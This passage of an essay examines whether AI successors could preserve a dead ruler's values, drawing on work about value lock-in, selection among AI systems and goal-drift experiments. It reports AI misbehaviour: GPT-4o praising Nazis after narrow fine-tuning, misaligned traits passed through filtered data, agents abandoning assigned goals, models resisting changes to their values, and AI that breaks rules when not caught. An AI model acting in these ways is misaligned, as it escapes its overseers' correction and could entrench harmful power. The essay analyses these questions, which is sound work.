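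Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have AI systems, not people, do the briefing and checking. Distant sites could also reject any verdict that their own copies didn't reach independently. These measures would make it hard for any one official to rewrite the founder once the institution was running. They would offer much less protection against the engineers who build the institution, who could alter the original before anyone copied it.

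### Values that no longer fit the world

A goal depends on concepts that can stop applying. A founder might have wanted the working class to rule, for example. The institution meant to carry out his wishes relies on AI that can do all the work more cheaply than people can, so there may soon be no working class. A fresh copy of him, asked what that goal now requires, might decide that the AI systems are now the workers, that everyone descended from workers should rule, or that history has reached its goal and the party can dissolve itself.

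Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise this as an especially difficult kind of drift. They answer that when the founder's values really are unclear, the judges can make a decision that everybody follows, which at least prevents the institution from splitting. This would protect the regime but perhaps not the doctrine, because after a few hundred such decisions the institution might be fully loyal to its judges while enforcing rules that the founder would have found strange.

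### A successor that nobody can correct

A living founder will want to be able to correct his AI successor, as Musk keeps correcting Grok. After he dies, anyone who still has that power can use it to change the values he gave the AI. The power therefore has to end at the right moment. The successor could overrule or even depose the founder if it ends too early, and whoever is at his bedside gains control if it ends too late. Lenin couldn't speak for the last ten months of his life, and it would have been hard to decide when his control should end or who should certify that it had.

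A founder might also not want to bind himself, since he could come to regret it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, describes AI-enforced agreements that could last indefinitely "even if both parties came to regret them". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody may be willing to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change.

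But rulers could make that decision in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those to secure 40 more, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". They could begin by protecting only their own position and make the doctrine permanent much later. Finnveden and his co-authors add that AGI might speed up wars and shifts of power so much that rulers would need far more stability just to stay safe within their own lifetimes. This concern for survival is probably the strongest reply to the objection about motive, because rulers have always wanted to survive the next ten years.

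Some founders might prefer copies of themselves as successors. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Stalin is an odd example because he wanted power for himself, so each copy might regard itself as the rightful Stalin and the others as rivals. Copies of a founder who cared mainly about a cause would be more likely to cooperate.

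An emulation that ran continuously could also change its mind, like any other ageless ruler. Restarting it from the same file for each case would prevent that, but it would then have to learn each time that the founder had died and what had happened since. MacAskill mentions another route, in which people become able to edit their own beliefs and a zealot makes his unshakeable.

MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and thinks parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A regime that chose its subjects' preferences would need even less policing than one that relied on indoctrination, though it could still persecute anyone its doctrine treated as an enemy.

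### Rival powers

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman focus on an institution with no serious rivals. MacAskill thinks that a single country could apply the same methods within its borders, and that the result would last if the country later came to dominate the world or could hold on to its share of power. Two such countries could sign a treaty and build all their police and military AI to obey it, if each could inspect the other's systems. He also describes a world where defending territory is so much easier than attacking it that borders never move. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found new weapons, but he thinks the advantage could become permanent once there was nothing left to invent.

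A reader of MacAskill's summary objected that several immortal institutions with conflicting values would compete, and that something like natural selection would shape the outcome. One answer is that selection needs differences in performance, so if AI systems were equally good at acquiring power whatever their ultimate goals, competition would mostly not favour one set of values over another.

That answer fails for an institution that has had to restrict itself. Forbidding philosophy might do it little harm, but stopping all technical progress would present it with Caplan's totalitarian dilemma and leave it behind its neighbours. North Korea has held off richer enemies, but whether a backward state could hold off enemies with far better AI is unknown. An institution with capable rivals would therefore probably have to keep changing, and would have to rely on its fresh copies and its tests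 to keep the founder's values as it changed.

### If reflection leads to the same place

The founder's values might not stay distinctive even if nobody interfered. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually find, institutions that started with quite different doctrines might all reach similar conclusions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this possibility seriously, and say that in that case their claim about preserving many different values would hold only for institutions that refused to investigate certain questions.

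Nobody knows whether reflection works like this. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, another essay in his series, "Convergence and Compromise", argues that the best possible future is a narrow target that humanity may very well miss. If so, we can't count on convergence on good values.

A founder must either let his AI successor think freely, and risk its concluding that he was wrong, or forbid it to think about the questions he cared about most. Fanatics would find it easier than most people to forbid this, since they are already certain of the answers, so the doctrines most likely to last would be those whose founders didn't want them examined.

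### Protecting democratic rules

People could use the same tools to protect elections or basic rights. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could be good if it resisted every source of change except a few that people endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. They also think some stability may be necessary to stop a worse group from imposing permanent values later.

Some constitutions already try to preserve their founders' values permanently. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the principle of human dignity. The ban works only as long as judges, soldiers and officials are willing to uphold it, but an AI enforcing it would not need their cooperation. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have preserved their values in a similar way by accident. Their liberal values have survived for about 250 years in a modified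 form, and might last much longer if the United States built the first superintelligent AI and designed the institutions that followed.

An AI institution built to preserve democracy would face many of the same difficulties as one built to preserve Leninism. If people could make digital copies of themselves, it would have to decide how many votes each person had. Its duties might also conflict. Suppose it had to remain in power, do what the population wanted and leave the population's beliefs alone. If a new technology led people to want a different system, the institution would have to abandon one of these duties.

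In March 1933 the German parliament voted, by more than the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, to let Hitler's government make laws without it. Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber. An AI guardian could have refused to recognise the vote because of the arrests. It is much harder to say what the guardian should have done if a free parliament had voted the same way.

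## Whether AI successors would keep the founder's values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an AI institution could probably eliminate almost all drift from its founder's values if it wanted to. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that our descendants, human or not, will move away from our values. If he is right, a founder would gain very little by replacing human heirs with AI systems.

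Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that human cultures are very plastic, that over the past 100,000 years they have changed at a rate that roughly follows technological and economic change, and that within about a century technology and the economy will probably change more than 50 times faster than they do now. If culture kept pace, two years would bring at least as much cultural change as a century does now, and ten years after his death a founder would be roughly as remote from the living as Martin Luther is from us.

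Hanson means some of this as reassurance. His 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* calls human-level AI systems literally our descendants and treats the urge to fight them for being strange as an evolutionary mistake. As Joe Carlsmith reconstructs his view in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Hanson denies that AI systems are more likely than future humans to murder everybody or hold worthless values. That wouldn't reassure a founder, who wants heirs that agree with him.

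MacAskill expects AI systems to break the old pattern because they need never die. In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson argues that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. People also change their values within a lifetime. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep changing what it does, and he writes that it "consistently rots".

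These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. A nation changes partly because its people die and others replace them, and an AI successor would remove that mechanism. A program from 1990 still contains exactly the instructions its programmers wrote. It rots only in the sense that it stops working as the machines, file formats and users around it change, and somebody then has to rewrite or discard it.

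But that kind of rot is a problem for a founder too. An AI successor that never changed would cope worse and worse with a changing world, but updating it could erase his values. Only a power without serious rivals could safely let its AI fall behind. Hanson doubts that such a power will arise, since the only route he finds even remotely adequate is a single AI that improves itself so fast that it overpowers everyone else. He still takes the danger of lasting central power seriously, and warns that MacAskill's remedies, such as central bodies strong enough to limit competition between countries, could bring about the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

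### Competition between AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a more specific reason to expect drift. Natural selection can occur in any population, biological or not, whose members vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how well they survive and spread. AI systems could easily meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different jobs, copy the designs that work and abandon the rest.

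Strict rules put an AI system at a competitive disadvantage. Hendrycks compares a system that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second has all the first one's options and more, so it will generally do better and more companies will adopt it. A founder's doctrine would restrict an AI successor in the same way. If the successor may not charge interest, trade with class enemies or employ heretics, it will sometimes have to pass up the best option.

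Even a small handicap can decide the outcome if it lasts long enough. Suppose that the founder's state starts with 99% of the world's output, and that its doctrine lets the remaining 1% grow faster by a factor of 1.01 each year. After t years the state's share is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 1.01ᵗ)

It would still have 97% after a century, but only 41% after five centuries and about 0.5% after a thousand years.

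Hendrycks thinks the number of generations matters more than the number of years. AI systems that rewrote their own code might change hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. He expects the systems least constrained by their programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that new technologies have favoured some values over others when the competing groups were of similar strength. In Forethought's paper they add that a group which already dominates, and has as many loyal AI systems as it wants, would be very unlikely to lose to a previously powerless faction because a new technology favoured that faction's values. The calculation above is consistent with this, since the founder's state loses its lead only by letting the rest of the world, which starts with 1% of output, grow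 undisturbed for centuries. With 99% of output, the founder's state could stop that growth at any time in the first few centuries.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that wild nature is the right comparison for AI. In an essay quoted in a comment on Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he points out that dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet most are friendly because breeders decide which ones have puppies. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry considers them still domesticated. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

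A living founder could select AI systems for loyalty in this way. After his death, somebody else would choose which models to keep, perhaps an heir with other ideas or the AI systems themselves. Even a committee faithful to the founder's doctrine would find a model's competence much easier to measure than its faithfulness. If the committee kept choosing the model with the best results in war and industry, it could lose a little of the doctrine each time without noticing.

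### Can a regime wall off its dogma?

A related argument is that AI systems that must believe a false doctrine will lose to systems that are free to follow the evidence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* expects fanatical movements to do bad science. This would do the most damage in a state that relied on AI for research, planning and defence, because one distorted system could undermine all three.

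One reply is that a regime can confine its dogma to politics and let its experts think freely about everything else. Stalin did this for physics but not for biology. In 1948 he backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology suffered for years. Soviet ideologists also planned a conference against modern physics for early 1949, but the leadership called it off, reportedly because the scientists building the atomic bomb said they needed relativity and quantum mechanics.

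Chinese AI companies already separate political restrictions from technical ability fairly well. DeepSeek's 2025 model often refused to discuss Chinese politics, yet it was close to the best American models at mathematics and programming when it came out.

However, refusing to discuss a subject is easier than believing something false about it, and training on one narrow subject can affect a model's behaviour on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The trained model gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it praised Nazi leaders. On selected questions it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

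Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model must have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

A founder who trained his successor to repeat convenient falsehoods about his life might therefore get a system that also misled his generals. He could perhaps avoid this by presenting the falsehoods in training as ceremony, which people recite but don't use to make decisions. That would protect the state's competence, but if a doctrine no longer affects any decision, only its wording has survived.

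### A hundred handovers

Values could also fade without competition, through small losses each time one model replaces another. If each model passes on a fraction f of the founder's values to the next, the share left after n handovers is fⁿ. If f is 99%, about 37% remains after 100 handovers.

| Share passed on each time | After 10 handovers | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
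| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | effectively zero |

Each model would have to pass on about 99.99% of the founder's values for 90% of them to survive 1,000 handovers. If a state replaced its main model once a year, 100 handovers would take a century. At a thousand changes an hour, the fastest rate Hendrycks mentions, 100 handovers would take six minutes.

As with a single AI tutor, the loss stops accumulating if every new model learns from the archived original. The hundredth model would then have 99% of the founder's values, like the first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use similar reasoning to explain why a group might hand power to an AI system that only mostly shared its values. If that system never had to hand over power again, the group might prefer it to many human generations, each passing on an imperfect copy. By the formula, one handover that kept 90% would preserve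 more of the original values than eleven handovers that each kept 99%.

Returning to the original is also difficult, because an old model may be a poor teacher for a much more capable one. A language model from 2020 could not have assessed whether one from 2026 had interpreted it correctly. A cautious founder could limit how much more capable each new model was, but would then fall behind any rivals.

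"99% of values" is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to count values and some matter more than others. If Stalin had 100 principles and a successor kept all but the one about never sharing power, it would soon be running a very different state.

The formula also assumes that every handover loses a little and that no later model recovers any of it. If each handover instead had a 1% chance of losing everything and otherwise lost nothing, the founder's values would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 handovers intact. If the errors pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel out, and the typical distance from the founder's values after 100 handovers would be about ten times the size of one error. If competition pushed every error in the same direction, the distance would be a hundred times the size.

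### Agents under pressure

Nobody has measured f for a real model. The nearest experiments test whether an AI agent keeps to an assigned goal when others try to persuade it to abandon that goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a fictional investment firm's portfolio. They instructed the agent to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent received share prices, news and emails, some of which pushed it towards profit without ordering it to change its goal.

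The drift score compared an agent's behaviour under pressure with its behaviour in an undisturbed run. An agent that put 80% of its available money into suitable shares when left alone and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. The test covered four models, with 20 random variations of the simulation.

Every model drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and the pressure favoured lower emissions, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the assigned goal was lower emissions and the pressure favoured profit. Blunter instructions to pursue one goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

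Drift was harder to prevent when the agent first had to pursue a temporary goal. Arike and colleagues told it to make money for a while so that it could cut emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no unsuitable shares in 240 runs, some of which had 64 quarters of the temporary goal, but in the hardest runs it sometimes failed to sell a few that it already owned. Across all the models, the agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting. Revolutionary governments have often had the same difficulty giving up emergency powers that were supposed to be temporary.

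The agents seem to drift mainly because they imitate what is already in the record. When Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier quarters with one long message of repeated text, most agents drifted much less, so length alone was not the cause. When they replaced the agents' past replies with gibberish, the agents drifted a great deal. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

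In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave the original test to seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found practically no drift over 30 quarters. They then had the newer models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted from the assigned goal over 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Some other models identified the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it.

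In a harder version, the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters and failed to switch back for ten more. Most of them invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters.

Of these experiments, this one most resembles a succession. It shows a weakness in relying on a sound original, because even a model with exactly the right instructions may continue a predecessor's mistakes if it learns its job from the predecessor's files. An AI successor that took over a police force halfway through a purge would have thousands of past decisions to imitate.

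Menon and colleagues also tested the opposite problem. They had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the instructions to favour lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This persistence would suit a founder only after his death, since a living founder would want the AI to follow his new instructions.

In these experiments, researchers typed goals into a prompt instead of testing values that a model had acquired in training, and the runs lasted for dozens of decisions rather than decades. In a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, Menon and colleagues found that how much drift a model inherited depended heavily on the setting. The results are therefore weak evidence of how fast a real AI successor would drift, but they do show that a model can know its goal and still fail to act on it.

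A model's general character can shift as well. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues identified a pattern in models' internal activity that tracks how closely they keep to the role of a helpful assistant. Models tended to leave that role when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on their own workings. Keeping that activity within a fixed range made their behaviour steadier. An AI ruler would often hear from desperate people, and it would probably have to consider its own nature at some point.

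### Traits hidden in numbers

Developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones, which can pass on traits unintentionally. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of this, called subliminal learning. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a "student" model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training.

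The same thing happened with more dangerous traits. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), student models of a misaligned teacher model produced harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations from the training data. A censor who read every line of that data would have found nothing wrong with it.

But *Subliminal Learning*, an earlier summary by Cloud, Le and colleagues, says that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, meaning that both started from the same weights. A founder's attitudes, and any corruption, could therefore spread unnoticed among closely related models. Neither would pass this way to a new generation that engineers had built from scratch, so someone would have to teach it the founder's attitudes deliberately.

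Subliminal learning may also be much weaker than it first appeared. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a common training method that requires little compute because it keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added numbers. They found that subliminal learning was strongest when this added set was medium-sized and disappeared when they retrained all the model's weights.

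It also depended on the text that opened each conversation. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in up to 50.4% of answers if the test began with the standard introduction used in training, which identified the model as Qwen. Without that introduction, the figure never exceeded 13.1%.

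Nief and colleagues worked mainly with two small open models, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how it fine-tunes its own models, so their result may not hold for larger systems. The traits in both studies, such as a preference for wolves, were also much simpler than a theory of class struggle. On present evidence, subliminal learning is too unreliable to preserve a founder's doctrine, though it remains a possible means of sabotage.

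### AI systems that train their successors

AI systems may soon control much of each handover to their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so there is reason for some caution about the figure. Hendrycks expects people to lose influence over the character of new AI systems once older systems run the projects that develop them.

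If an AI successor trained its own replacement, this could reduce or increase drift, depending on the successor's values. A successor that still held the founder's values could compare its replacement's answers with its own on millions of questions, far more than any human teacher could. But a successor whose values had already drifted could do the same, and would presumably pass on its own values instead of the founder's.

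Arike and colleagues note that language models have sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. In an AI successor, this tendency would protect the founder's doctrine, but it would protect a mistake by the original engineers equally well.

### Which way would an AI successor drift?

Stalin's heirs had personal reasons to end the terror. Vyacheslav Molotov had been one of Stalin's closest associates for decades, but the police arrested his wife, Polina Zhemchuzhina, in 1949, and Stalin turned on Molotov in 1952. Beria released Zhemchuzhina within days of Stalin's death. Everyone in the new leadership was safer if the leaders stopped killing one another. The heirs Caplan describes, who lost their resolve when they saw how people lived abroad, also had something to gain from a milder regime.

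An AI successor would have no relatives in the camps and wouldn't grow old fearing the next ruler. It might still want to survive, but mass arrests wouldn't threaten it the way they threatened Molotov. Even if its values changed a great deal, it might have no reason to be less harsh.

Stalin's successor was likely to be milder than he was because almost everyone was. There is no comparable population of AI rulers, so an AI successor whose values drifted would have no such average to move towards. The direction of its drift would depend on its earlier training, its records and pressure from its rivals.

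An AI successor built on today's models might become more moderate than its founder. Arike and colleagues found that emails pressing an agent to abandon its goal worked best when they appealed to its helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into nearly all commercial models. If a founder added a harsh doctrine to such a model, it might abandon the doctrine when his subjects pleaded with it. A ruler with enough money could train a model without those traits, although most of the human writing it learned from would still condemn cruelty.

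Other pressures could make a successor harsher. GPT-4o also had the usual training in harmlessness, but after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of insecure code it sometimes praised Nazis. Harshness can also grow while the doctrine stays the same. In July 1937 Stalin's secret police issued Order No. 00447, which set regional quotas totalling about 76,000 executions and 193,000 sentences to prison or the camps. Regional officials asked for higher quotas, and by the end of the campaign in November 1938 the police had shot about 387,000 people under the order.

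Those officials were afraid of reporting too few enemies. An AI successor could make the same error without fear if it learned from one-sided records. The records would show every plot it had missed, but they might never show which of its prisoners had been innocent. Each missed plot would then lead it to suspect more people, with nothing to correct it. Stalin ended the campaign of 1937–38 and blamed the head of the police for its excesses, but an AI successor with final authority would have nobody above it who could do the same.

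An AI successor could also end up with values that neither the founder nor his victims would recognise. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI doesn't reliably give it the goals its trainers intended. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, but people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. Similarly, an AI trained to keep the people loyal might end up wanting whatever most resembled loyalty, such as perfect recitation scores or full public squares on the founder's birthday. The regime and its slogans would then survive without the founder's reasons for wanting power.

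Hanson objects that this argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to human descendants who had changed through culture or selection. He also thinks people can probably learn something about an AI's later behaviour from its training, and that there may be a long period in which they can observe AI systems and reward the behaviour they like. Falk Lieder, a commenter on his post, adds that engineers could predict many of these mistakes, since an animal that can't measure nutrition directly has to rely on a cue like sweetness. Erich Grunewald replies that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries in that way.

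People living under an AI successor might be better off if its values drifted away from the founder's. Althaus and co-authors suggest that the worst futures may come from AI that faithfully serves a fanatic. People would have little to lose from such a change if the founder was as cruel as Stalin, but they could lose a great deal if he was an ordinary autocrat.
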